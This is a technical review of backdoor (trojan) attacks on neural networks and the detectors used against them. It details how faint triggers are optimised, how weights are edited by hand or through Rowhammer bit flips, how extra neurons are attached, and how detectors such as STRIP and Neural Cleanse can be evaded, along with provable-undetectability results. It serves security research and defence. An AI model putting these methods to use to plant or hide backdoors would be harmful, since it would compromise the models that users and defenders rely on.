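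Li and colleagues split the search into two phases. In the first, they keep $\lambda$ small and adjust the noise until the anchor neuron passes a chosen threshold. In the second, they keep $\theta$ small and shrink the trigger until its norm reaches a target value. They lower the step size exponentially during this phase because large steps could undo the gain in activation. At the end, they clip every value of the trigger to between 0 and 255. Because they add the trigger to the picture, it can only brighten pixels.

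### Freezing the least useful pixels

The l0 norm needs a different method, because it is a count. Making a changed pixel slightly fainter leaves the count the same, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. The attacker instead starts with every pixel available and eliminates them one at a time. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gap between the anchor neuron's value and its target, and the gradient $\delta$ of this gap with respect to each pixel.
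2. Move the pixels that are still free one step in the direction that reduces the gap.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new position, and call it $g$.
4. Find the free pixel with the smallest product $\delta_i g_i$ and freeze it for good.

The product estimates how much a pixel contributed, because the first gradient determines how far the pixel moved and the second measures how much each unit of movement reduces the gap. In the four-pixel example, the products are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the first three rounds freeze the last three pixels. The attacker can then raise the remaining pixel to 4.

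For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, reducing the trigger to nine pixels takes about 1,015 rounds. Li and colleagues saw the activation stay high for most of these rounds and then drop sharply, which helped them decide how many pixels to keep. In their example, the anchor neuron's activation was 1.88 when nine pixels remained, and further optimisation of those nine raised it to 3.07. The frozen pixels still hold leftover noise, so the attacker presumably blanks them before using the trigger. The method is also greedy, so it can permanently freeze a pixel that would later have become useful in combination with others.

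The l-infinity version has a problem of its own. A penalty on the largest change affects only one pixel at a time, and the search ends up switching back and forth between two poor solutions. Li and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_i \max(\alpha_i - \varrho,\, 0)$$

The penalty applies to the amount by which each pixel exceeds a cap $\varrho$. The cap starts at 1, and the attacker multiplies it by 0.9 whenever all the pixels are below it. The cap falls below 0.1 after 22 reductions.

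### How well the faint triggers work

Li and colleagues plant the trigger by retraining the clean network on its original training set, with stamped images making up about 5% of the total. Their algorithm appears to update every layer, whereas TrojanNN updates only those after the anchor neuron.

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes and a tenth as many images per class) and the GTSRB road sign dataset.

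| Dataset | Clean accuracy before the attack | ASR with l2 triggers | ASR with l0 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.48% | Above 90% at every norm tested | Above 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44% | Above 90% at every norm tested | Rises to 100% with more pixels |
| GTSRB | 95.31% | Above 80% only when the norm exceeds 9 | Higher than with l2 |

Clean accuracy fell only slightly. The largest drop on CIFAR-100 was 0.58 points, for a single-pixel trigger. The l0 triggers were quicker to learn, which Li and colleagues attribute to their regular shapes.

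The weak result for l2 triggers on road signs depends on the set-up. When Li and colleagues used a different, eight-layer network and stamped 10% of the images, a trigger with an l2 norm of only 1 reached an ASR of 91.9%, with a clean accuracy of 94.5%. How faint a trigger can be depends partly on how many stamped images the attacker can use.

They also compared the three designs with a TrojanNN trigger planted the same way, using 5% stamped images. The dataset was probably CIFAR-10, judging by the clean accuracies.

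| Trigger | Anchor neuron, before and after the search | l2 norm | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | 0.33, 0.54 | 23.7 | 91.5% | 100% |
| l2 | 1.09, 3.49 | 20.0 | 91.0% | 96.4% |
| l0 | 0.30, 1.09 | 24.0 | 91.2% | 99.8% |
| l-infinity | 0.01, 0.22 | 6.1 | 91.2% | 99.5% |

The l2 and l0 searches raised the anchor neuron's activation by factors of 3.2 and 3.6, well short of the intended 10. The l-infinity search raised it by a factor of 17, but from a starting value close to zero.

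### Does the anchor neuron matter?

Li and colleagues argue that the attack succeeds because the trigger excites the anchor neuron. As evidence, they added each trigger to 10,000 test images and measured the neuron's average value in the trojaned networks. It rose from 0.22 to 0.63 with the l2 trigger, from 0.31 to 0.99 with the l0 trigger and from 0.20 to 0.72 with the l-infinity trigger.

These measurements come from networks that had already been retrained, and the retraining itself could have made the neuron respond. The comparison with TrojanNN also fits the argument poorly, since its trigger raised the neuron's activation by the smallest factor yet had the highest ASR.

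Another attack in the same paper adds to the doubt. It hides the word "Apple", repeated many times, in the lowest bits of the pixel values, and its design doesn't use any neurons. After retraining on pictures altered this way, road-sign networks assigned 92.6% to 98.9% of altered test pictures to the target class in three pairings of classes. When Li and colleagues changed the labels without hiding any text, the rate was 2% or less. Each of these triggers had to work on pictures from only one class, which is an easier task. Still, a network retrained on real images can evidently learn a very faint pattern that was not computed from its neurons. A more direct test would plant random noise with the same norm as the optimised trigger and compare the two success rates.

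### Figures that disagree

Li and colleagues write that retraining took only five epochs, or passes through the training images, but also that l2 triggers needed more than ten. The first figure may apply only to the easier l0 triggers.

The l-infinity norms are harder to reconcile. According to the text, the search gets stuck when the norm is below 0.6, so the tests use larger values. Yet the visibility scores and neuron measurements are for a norm of 0.1, and a sample picture has a norm of 0.16. This would make sense if 0.6 were a misprint for 0.06, but the paper doesn't confirm this. The text also describes l-infinity triggers as changing the image more than l2 triggers do, but in the comparison above, the l-infinity trigger has an l2 norm of 6.1 and the l2 trigger has one of 20.

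The scale of these norms is also uncertain. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, an l-infinity norm of 0.1 would be a tenth of one brightness step, which rounding would remove when the image was saved. A scale from 0 to 1 is more plausible, and 0.1 is then about 25 steps. But on that scale, an l2 norm of 10 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image would change each value by 46 steps, which would be visible. The two norms may therefore be on different scales, so comparing them isn't a reliable way to tell which trigger is fainter.

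### Scoring visibility

Li and colleagues measured visibility with two scores that a computer calculates from the original picture and the stamped one. The first is the Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS). It aligns the two pictures, divides them into blocks and multiplies three ratios for each block. If the average brightness of a block is $m$ in one picture and $n$ in the other, the brightness ratio equals

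$$1 - \frac{(m-n)^2}{m^2+n^2+C}$$

where $C$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The contrast ratio has the same form, and the last ratio measures how closely the two patterns of light and dark match. PASS is the average over all blocks, and identical pictures score 1.

The same change in brightness can lower the score much more in a dark area than in a bright one. Brightening a block from an average of 100 to 110 gives a brightness ratio of 0.995, but brightening one from 10 to 20 gives 0.80. An attacker can therefore get a better score by placing the trigger on bright areas.

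The second score, LPIPS, measures how far apart the two pictures' internal activations are in a separate neural network. Identical pictures score 0, so a lower LPIPS is better for the attacker. The table gives the average scores, along with those for the single-pixel trigger from BadNets.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, PASS | CIFAR-10, LPIPS | CIFAR-100, PASS | CIFAR-100, LPIPS | GTSRB, PASS | GTSRB, LPIPS |
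|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | 0.9610 | 0.0414 | 0.9543 | 0.0403 | 0.8920 | 0.0321 |
| l2 norm of 10 | 0.9980 | 0.0156 | 0.9972 | 0.0134 | 0.9911 | 0.0062 |
| l0 norm of 5 | 0.9908 | 0.0313 | 0.9897 | 0.0259 | 0.9614 | 0.0257 |
| l-infinity norm of 0.1 | 0.9900 | 0.0295 | 0.9685 | 0.0228 | 0.8904 | 0.0286 |
| BadNets, one pixel | 0.9916 | 0.0079 | Not given | Not given | 0.9909 | 0.0063 |

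The l2 trigger has a clearly better PASS than TrojanNN on every dataset, and the l0 trigger is better by a smaller margin. Li and colleagues claim that all three of their designs beat TrojanNN, but the l-infinity trigger scores slightly worse on road signs. The l2 trigger's advantage on CIFAR-10 is larger in the early draft of the paper, which lists TrojanNN's PASS as 0.8998 instead of the later 0.9610. The l2 trigger's own score hardly differs between the two versions.

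The BadNets row gives reason to doubt the scores as a measure of how noticeable a trigger is. On CIFAR-10, its single altered pixel has about half the LPIPS of the l2 trigger and scores better than the l0 trigger on both measures. Yet a person checking for triggers would notice a lone bright pixel in the corner of a picture. Both scores measure how similar two pictures are overall, while an inspector looks for something odd in one picture, usually without the original for comparison. The scores are good evidence that the l2 trigger alters the picture less than TrojanNN's does, but it would take an experiment with people to show whether they would miss it.

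### Hidden from people, hidden from detectors

The early draft describes the triggers as invisible to both human inspection and detection methods, but PASS and LPIPS are relevant only to human inspection. In tests by Li and colleagues, Neural Cleanse, which detects trojans by reconstructing triggers, flagged the true target class for all three designs when the trigger worked on pictures of any class. A program that examines single images may also find traces in their frequencies that a person would not see.

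Exciting an anchor neuron can make detection easier. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) points out that neurons involved in a trojan regularly have higher activations when the trigger is present, which gives a defender a way to find and remove them. A penalty on the trigger's norm doesn't prevent this, and the first term of Li and colleagues' objective is designed to increase the activation. The 2025 attack limits how much each pixel can change, to hide the trigger from people, and separately applies known defences while planting the trojan, to make it harder to find or remove by examining the weights.

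### Later triggers that use the same idea

Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, argue that a good trigger should be both small and faint, and that earlier designs achieved at most one of these. Their attack, SIBA, changes at most $k$ pixels, each by no more than $\epsilon$. In the four-pixel example, a limit of two pixels and a maximum change of 3 gives the trigger 3, 3, 0, 0, which brings the neuron to exactly 12. With the same limit on change but only one pixel, the neuron could not exceed 9.

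SIBA uses no anchor neuron. It computes how strongly each pixel affects a clean network's error on the target class, and from time to time selects the $k$ pixels with the strongest effect. It moves these by a fixed step, clips any change beyond $\epsilon$ and sets the change at all other pixels to zero. Gao and colleagues also start from a two-level search, but they substitute a network trained once on clean data because retraining for every candidate trigger would take too long. A simpler approach, which applies a random mask to an existing invisible trigger, often failed, especially on larger images. They attribute this mostly to the position of the changed pixels, which matters more when the trigger is small and faint.

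*TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) applies the same pair of limits to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise from a random starting image in many steps. The attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise, and the trojaned model generates a picture of the attacker's choice. As in the attack by Li and colleagues, the attacker keeps the clean model's weights fixed while searching for the trigger. The aim is to find a pattern that already moves the output toward the chosen picture, so that later training has less to change. On benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, this gave an ASR above 85% with 0.5% of the training data altered, while earlier attacks typically needed to alter 10%.

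The mathematical constraint that makes a mark on a photograph hard to see is used in TooBad mainly to evade detectors. Truong and Le write that without it, existing defences could still detect the trigger, because the starting noise no longer resembled ordinary random noise.

Two other designs from 2026 compute a trigger from a network's internal activations and then edit the weights directly. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) train a simple classifier to separate the activations of one class from those of another. They take the direction that best separates the two, set all but its largest entries to zero, and use it in place of the anchor neuron. The trigger pushes a picture's activations along this direction, from its own class toward the target.

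Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, stay closer to the method of Li and colleagues. They limit the change to each pixel and search for a trigger that raises a small set of values in the layer that feeds the final part of the network, with a penalty on changes to all the other values. Li and colleagues pick the neuron with the largest weight into the target class, so a defender who knows the rule can check that neuron for every class. Choudhary and colleagues instead choose their set at random. In ResNet-18, they would use at most 22 of the layer's 512 values, and the defender would not know which. Choudhary and colleagues credit their overall plan to an earlier attack that edits weights by hand, so the two groups may have reached the same idea for the trigger independently.

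## Trojans written directly into the weights

Most of the attacks described so far retrain a network's later layers or the whole network. An attacker can also change a small number of weights, flip a few of the bits that store them, or add extra neurons. These attacks need much less training, sometimes none, and some work on a network that has already passed its security checks.

### Retraining a few chosen weights

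*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who has broken into a computer running a neural network and can overwrite the network's weights in memory. Replacing the whole network could mean sending over a hundred megabytes, which might set off an alarm. The attacker therefore develops the trojan on a copy of the network elsewhere and sends only the weights that changed.

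The method, masked retraining, starts with stamped and relabelled images like those in BadNets. The attacker computes the average gradient of the network's error on this dataset for every weight, keeps the $k$ weights with the largest gradients in each layer, and repeats this update:

$$\Delta\theta \leftarrow \Delta\theta - \eta\,(m \circ \nabla)$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the weights and $\nabla$ is the gradient. The step size $\eta$ and the mask $m$ work as in TrojanNN, except that the mask selects weights instead of pixels. With gradients of 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7 and $k = 2$, the attacker would change the first and fourth weights. An attacker who wants to overwrite a single block of memory would instead change the best adjacent pair, the first and second weights.

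The table shows what happened when Costales and colleagues changed one block of weights in every layer. They chose the trigger, a four-pixel pattern, by hand, so this attack does not use input inversion.

| Weights changed per layer | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, ASR | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 8.9% | 95.0% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 88.2% | 24.3% | 87.8% | 79.7% |
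| 100 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 92.9% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 98.5% |

The ASR before the attack is close to the 10% expected with ten classes.

They then restricted the changes to 250 weights in each of four layers of the CIFAR-10 network, about 0.002% of its 45.9 million weights. Changing scattered weights with the largest gradients gave a clean accuracy of 92.2% and an ASR of 92.8%, while changing blocks picked at random gave 89.0% and 82.5%. The attacker needs some real images, but 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data was enough for an ASR of 93.5% with 1,000 weights changed per layer.

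Costales and colleagues did not run a model-level detector, because their attacker strikes after any inspection. They did design the attack to evade STRIP, an input detector that blends each picture with others and flags it if the network's answers remain unusually certain. During retraining, they penalised any shift in the average and spread of this certainty. On MNIST, this made the values for clean and stamped digits nearly identical, but lowered the ASR from 99.97% to 95.2% and clean accuracy from 99.1% to 97.4%. They conclude that STRIP would miss the trojan, but they base this on the overlap between the two distributions rather than on a measured detection rate.

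### Building a trojan by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, do without retraining. Their attacker has the finished weights and 50 to 250 sample images, and looks for neurons that the network hardly uses. In a network whose layers are fully connected, the attack has five steps:

1. Set each neuron's output to zero in turn, and list the neurons whose absence does not lower accuracy on the sample.
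2. From this list, choose the 3% to 10% of neurons in each layer whose values differ most between plain and stamped images.
3. Enlarge the weights leading into these neurons, changing signs where necessary, until their values on plain and stamped images barely overlap.
4. Lower each neuron's bias until its value on plain images is about zero.
5. Enlarge the weights from the chosen neurons to the target class.

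The fourth step protects the trojan from a user who continues training the network on clean images. Suppose a neuron's value is 2 on clean images and 9 on stamped ones. Lowering its bias by 2 changes these values to 0 and 7. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so further training on clean images barely changes the outgoing weights of a neuron that stays at zero on those images.

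Many image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, whose filters slide across the image and respond most strongly where the image matches their pattern. Hong and colleagues overwrite one to three filters in the first layer with a copy of the trigger. They then pass images with and without the trigger through the network and use the average difference as the pattern for the next layer's filters. To avoid conspicuous values, they keep the new weights below the largest existing weight in the layer.

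In deeper networks, the attacker also optimises the trigger to increase the difference between plain and stamped images at a middle layer, then edits only the layers after that one. Optimising the trigger is again input inversion, and the last three rows of the table depend on it.

| Network and trigger | Clean accuracy before | Handcrafted: clean accuracy, ASR | Poisoned: clean accuracy, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
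| MNIST, fully connected, square | 97% | 95%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, checkerboard | 92% | 91%, 97% | 91%, 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, watermark | 92% | 92%, 100% | 94%, 100% |
| Faces, Inception-ResNet, watermark | 98% | 99%, 99% | 98%, 97% |

On MNIST, Neural Cleanse flagged the handcrafted networks at most 10% of the time when the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels, or about 18% of the image. With an 8-by-8 trigger, it flagged none of them after the attacker weakened the trojan to an ASR of 93%. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that works on nearly every image, so larger or less reliable triggers are harder for it to find. But a BadNets attacker could also enlarge or weaken the trigger, so these results are weak evidence that editing weights by hand makes a trojan harder to detect.

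A statistical check of the weights did not single out the handcrafted networks. Another test, which compared the curvature of the network's error on clean and stamped images, identified the poisoned networks but not the handcrafted ones. A defender must already know the trigger to run this test. After fine-pruning, which deletes filters that are inactive on clean images, the handcrafted trojans' ASR was 9 to 27 points higher than that of poisoned ones on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but 5 to 17 points lower on CIFAR-10.

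### Flipping stored bits

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses certain parts of the main memory so often that it flips bits in nearby cells. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes a trojan that an attacker could insert this way into a network already in use.

Their networks store each weight in eight bits. The first bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a weight of 5 is 00000101. Flipping the second bit changes it to 69, while raising it only to 8, or 00001000, takes three flips. The number of flips is therefore a poor guide to how much a weight has changed.

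The attacker knows the architecture and the weights, has a small batch of test images (128 for CIFAR-10), and targets the last layer. The attacker ranks the neurons that feed the target class by the gradients of their weights and keeps the highest-ranked ones, then uses input inversion to produce a trigger that pushes these neurons toward a value of 10, much as in TrojanNN. Finally, the attacker retrains only the chosen weights on a copy of the network and lists the bits that differ from the original.

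Rakin and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with 88 million weight bits and a clean accuracy of 91.9%. The trigger covered about a tenth of the image.

| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| 24 | 84 | 82.3% | 91.9% |
| 97 | 413 | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| 188 | 803 | 89.2% | 95.6% |

Rakin and colleagues advertise an ASR of 92% from 84 flips, but those flips lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points. Keeping the drop below three points took 413 flips. On a different network, VGG-16, their attack changed 150 weights and TrojanNN changed 5,120. Their ASRs were similar, at 93.2% and 93.7%, but TrojanNN left clean accuracy slightly higher, at 88.2% compared with 86.3%.

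The bit-flip paper does not test a detector. It argues that the attack is practically immune to existing detectors because the attacker chooses when to flip the bits, and running a detector continuously would take too many resources. This argument depends on when defenders run a detector, and gives no reason to think that one would miss the trojan if it were run after the flips.

An attacker may not be able to make 84 precise flips in practice. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) criticises earlier designs for assuming that Rowhammer can flip any bit with perfect precision, and presents what it describes as the first complete attack on real hardware. According to the summary in *BridgeHammer* (2026), that attack allows at most one intended flip per memory page (a fixed-size block) and has to tolerate unwanted flips nearby. An attack that needs fewer flips is therefore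 much easier to carry out.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips to one. Their attack, OneFlip, targets full-precision networks, which store each weight in 32 bits. In a passage quoted by CISO2CISO, they report an average ASR of 99.6% and an average loss of 0.06% in clean accuracy. They tested the attack on four image datasets and several architectures, and claim that it resists backdoor defences. *BridgeHammer* describes the result more cautiously, as showing that one flip can be enough on some models.

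One bit can matter so much partly because some of the 32 bits in a full-precision weight hold an exponent. A weight of 0.00586, for example, is about $1.5 \times 2^{-8}$. Flipping one bit of its exponent can turn the −8 into 0, which makes the weight 1.5, or 256 times as large. An eight-bit weight has no exponent, but *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents an attack called SOLEFLIP that plants a trojan with a single flip in these lower-precision networks too.

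Other designs relax different requirements. *Deep-TROJ* (2024) points out that earlier attacks on running networks mainly corrupt the last layer, which suggests an obvious place for a defender to look. Its attack flips bits in the records of where a block of weights is stored, so that the computer reads a substitute block. *Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) attacks networks that the attacker only partly knows.

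### Attaching extra neurons

*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that leaves every original weight unchanged and attaches a tiny second network called TrojanNet, a name easily confused with TrojanNN. The attacker must be able to add neurons and connections but needs no training data and never retrains the original network.

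TrojanNet has 32 neurons in four layers and sees only a patch of four by four pixels. Each trigger sets five of the 16 pixels to black and the rest to white, which allows 4,368 different patterns. Tang and colleagues train the module to recognise these patterns and to output zeros for anything else, such as random pieces of photographs. It needs this training only once, and the attacker can then attach it to many different classifiers. A final layer merges the module's output with the original network's:

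$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\alpha\, y_{\text{trojan}} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{original}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Tang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7 and $\tau$ to 0.1. Suppose the original network gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Without a trigger, the module adds nothing and the softmax receives 2.7, 0.3 and 0, so the first class still has the highest probability, at 86%. If the picture carries the trigger for the third class, the last number rises to 7 and that class gets 99%.

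In tests on four image datasets, the attack had an ASR of 100% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Every class had its own trigger, including all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. BadNets was much less effective with several targets. On road signs, its ASR fell from 97.4% with one target class to 52.3% with eight.

Tang and colleagues also ran two detectors, Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect, on road-sign networks. Both flagged BadNets and TrojanNN but gave TrojanNet about the same score as a clean network. The TrojanNN trigger came from input inversion, but the retraining used real training images instead of computed substitutes.

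Tang and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified formula for a trojaned network:

$$y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)\,(1 - h(x))$$

Here $f$ is the original network, $g$ gives the attacker's answer, and $h$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Detectors of this kind start from clean images and follow the gradient of the output. The trojan's part of that gradient is $g'h + h'g$. The first term is zero on clean images because $h$ is zero. Training the module to ignore random patches makes $h'$ very small as well, so the gradient hardly points toward the trigger. Searching inside the network may work better. In a preliminary test, Tang and colleagues looked for the pattern that most activates a neuron in the module and found the trigger's position.

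*LoneNeuron* (Zeyan Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), by a different team from TrojanNN, adds a single neuron after the first convolutional layer, using seven lines of code. The neuron responds to a chosen pattern in that layer's output. Many faint changes to the pixels produce the same pattern, so the attacker can give every picture a different trigger. The attacker finds these changes by working backwards from the layer's output to the pixels, which resembles input inversion but through only one layer. The attacker also retrains the network to respond to the neuron, with or without the original training data. The paper reports that the trojan had a 100% attack success rate with no loss of clean accuracy on eight networks and five datasets, and that it evaded nine detectors.

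Anyone who reads the code of either attack could notice the added parts. In a survey of 400 people by Zeyan Liu and colleagues, 54.8% of security researchers said they would inspect the source code of a third-party model, as did 44.6% of machine-learning researchers, 21.8% of practitioners and 19.4% of students. These answers are self-reported, so the true shares may well be lower. An attacker can also avoid adding parts by overwriting existing parts of the network, as Hong and colleagues do with filters.

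### Checking against a trusted copy

All these attacks make the network differ from the original, and finding a difference is much easier than recognising a trojan. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. If the publisher posts the original's hash, a user can tell that a download differs without knowing anything about triggers. The comparison that works depends on what the attacker altered.

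| Attack | Trigger from input inversion | Stored model differs from original | Architecture differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked retraining in memory | No | No | No |
| Handcrafted weights | In deeper networks | Yes | No |
| TBT | Yes | No | No |
| TrojanNet | No | Yes | Yes |
| LoneNeuron | A related step | Yes | Yes |

To detect changes in memory, the defender has to compare the running weights with the stored ones, and repeat the check because the attacker may attack at any time. Rakin and colleagues consider error-correcting memory and Intel's protected memory regions as existing protections, but cite Rowhammer attacks that bypass both. If the attacker may have added a neuron, the defender has to check the program that defines the layers as well as the weights file. Zeyan Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that none of the popular model-sharing platforms enforced integrity checks.

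A comparison also requires a clean original. If a company pays someone to train a network and the trainer plants the trojan before delivery, the hash will still match. Hong and colleagues suggest that the trainer should supply a cryptographic proof that they followed the agreed procedure. This is currently difficult, partly because the same training run can give slightly different results on the same hardware.

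### Trojans that are provably undetectable

In most papers on trojans, "undetectable" means that the detectors the researchers tried did not work. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define the word mathematically. A trojan is undetectable if no polynomial-time program can tell the distribution of networks produced by the attacker's algorithm from the distribution produced by an honest training algorithm noticeably better than by guessing. The attacker can use a secret key to slightly change any input so that the network's answer is reversed.

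The definition has a weaker, black-box version, in which the detector can only submit inputs and receive outputs, and a stronger, white-box version, in which it can also read the weights.

The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The trojaned network treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the attacker's chosen output. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). Someone who reads the weights may notice the part that verifies signatures but cannot find an input that activates the trojan. Trigger reconstruction would therefore fail on such a network even if inspecting its structure revealed the trojan.

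The main white-box construction applies to a much narrower kind of network, with one hidden layer and two possible answers:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The honest algorithm draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. The attacker draws the vectors from another distribution that looks random, but chooses it so that adding the secret key to the input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every term in the sum, and therefore of the answer. For example, $\cos(2\pi \times 0.1)$ is 0.81 and $\cos(2\pi \times 0.6)$ is −0.81. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A second construction, for networks that replace negative values with zero, relies on a different hardness assumption.

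The attacker needs to tamper only with the random numbers, so a proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data must also cover how the trainer chose those numbers.

These results show that undetectable trojans can exist, not that the attacks in use are undetectable. In the white-box construction, the first layer keeps its random values, whereas training an ordinary deep network changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a trojan could survive that training. They also think data poisoning would probably fail their white-box test, because existing detectors find statistical traces of it. The results also don't rule out repair. Averaging the network's outputs over noisy copies of the input can neutralise a trojan if the noise is large compared with the trigger, though too much noise makes the network inaccurate.

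*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors installed through training data rather than by editing weights directly. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggered, and installs it by training on 1,000 examples labelled by that rule. A defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a network that follows the rule about as well. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way. In tests on four language models, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and failed when it was cryptographically hard.

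The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a network does not have. It concerns recovering the rule, not detecting that a trojan is present. It requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the test inputs, so it does not seem to cover TrojanNN, which retrains on computed substitutes. It also does not apply to an attacker who writes the rule directly into the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that does this, and a 2025 result by Christiano and colleagues that some backdoors are impossible to defend against when the attacker can choose the network's function directly.

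## Detectors that reconstruct the trigger in pixel space

A defender with a downloaded network and some clean pictures can try to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, the defender searches for a pattern that makes the network assign pictures from the other classes to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably an attacker's target. Neural Cleanse, the main detector of this kind, describes the pattern by its pixels, whereas some later detectors describe it by its effect on the network's internal activations.

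The search resembles the input inversion in TrojanNN, but the defender doesn't know which neuron the attacker chose and has to work from the network's output. Liu and colleagues had little success when they computed a trigger from the output on a blank background. A defender can avoid this problem by optimising the trigger on many real pictures at once, so that it has to outweigh their contents.

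### How Neural Cleanse searches

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a candidate trigger with two sets of numbers. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the picture there. Stamping the candidate on a picture $x$ gives

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

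where $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's position and $c$ is the colour channel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. If a pixel has a brightness of 200, the pattern has 40 there and the mask is 0.25, the result is 160. A BadNets patch needs only zeros and ones, but the values in between let gradient descent adjust the mask gradually.

For each class $t$, the defender then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

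$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean pictures, $f$ is the network, and the loss $\ell$ is large when the network's answer is not $t$. The second term is the mask's size, measured by its l1 norm. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the candidate trigger sends more than 99% of the clean pictures to class $t$. They repeat the search for every class and compare the mask sizes.

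The method rests on a pair of inequalities. If $|T_t|$ is the size of the attacker's trigger for class $t$, and $\delta_i$ is the size of the smallest change that sends every picture to class $i$, then

$$\delta_t \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i$$

The first inequality holds almost by definition, since the attacker's own trigger is one change that works. It can fail in practice if the trigger works only on some classes, or if the search gets stuck before reaching the smallest change. The second is an assumption that requires the trigger to be small and every class without a trojan to need a large change.

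Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class to search a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in total, and estimated that a full search of the 2,622-class TrojanNN networks would take up to 17 days. They found that the ranking of the classes settles after about ten rounds of optimisation. A defender can therefore stop early, finish the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks, and add 100 random classes to estimate the normal range. On the 1,283-class network, this took 1.3 hours and gave the target class nearly the same score as the full search.

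### Deciding which mask is too small

Neural Cleanse measures how unusual a mask is with the median absolute deviation (MAD). Let $s_i$ be the mask size for class $i$ and $\tilde{s}$ the median of all the sizes. The MAD is the median distance from that median, and each class gets an anomaly index:

$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i |s_i - \tilde{s}|, \qquad a_t = \frac{|s_t - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

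The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Using medians keeps one extreme value from distorting the scale used to judge it.

Suppose a network has ten classes with mask sizes of 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105 and 20. The median is 99.5 and the median distance from it is 2.5, so the last class has an index of $79.5 / (1.4826 \times 2.5)$, or about 21. If its mask size were 97, both medians would stay the same, the index would be about 0.7, and the detector would miss the trojan.

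The result also depends on the other classes. With sizes of 40, 60, 75, 90, 100, 110, 125, 140, 160 and 20, the last mask is as small as in the first case, but the MAD is 32.5 and the index only 1.6. An attacker can evade detection by making the target's mask larger or by making the other masks smaller or more varied. If most of the classes are targets, the median comes from a trojaned class. The only outliers are then the large masks of the clean classes, which Neural Cleanse ignores.

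According to Wang and colleagues, a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This overstates the evidence, because the detector applies the rule to every class. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of ordinary classes would fall that far below the median, or about one class in a clean road-sign network with 43 classes. Real mask sizes seem to have fewer small outliers than a normal distribution would, since every clean network Wang and colleagues tested stayed below 2. False flags still occur, and in one trojaned face network Neural Cleanse flagged 23 classes besides the target.

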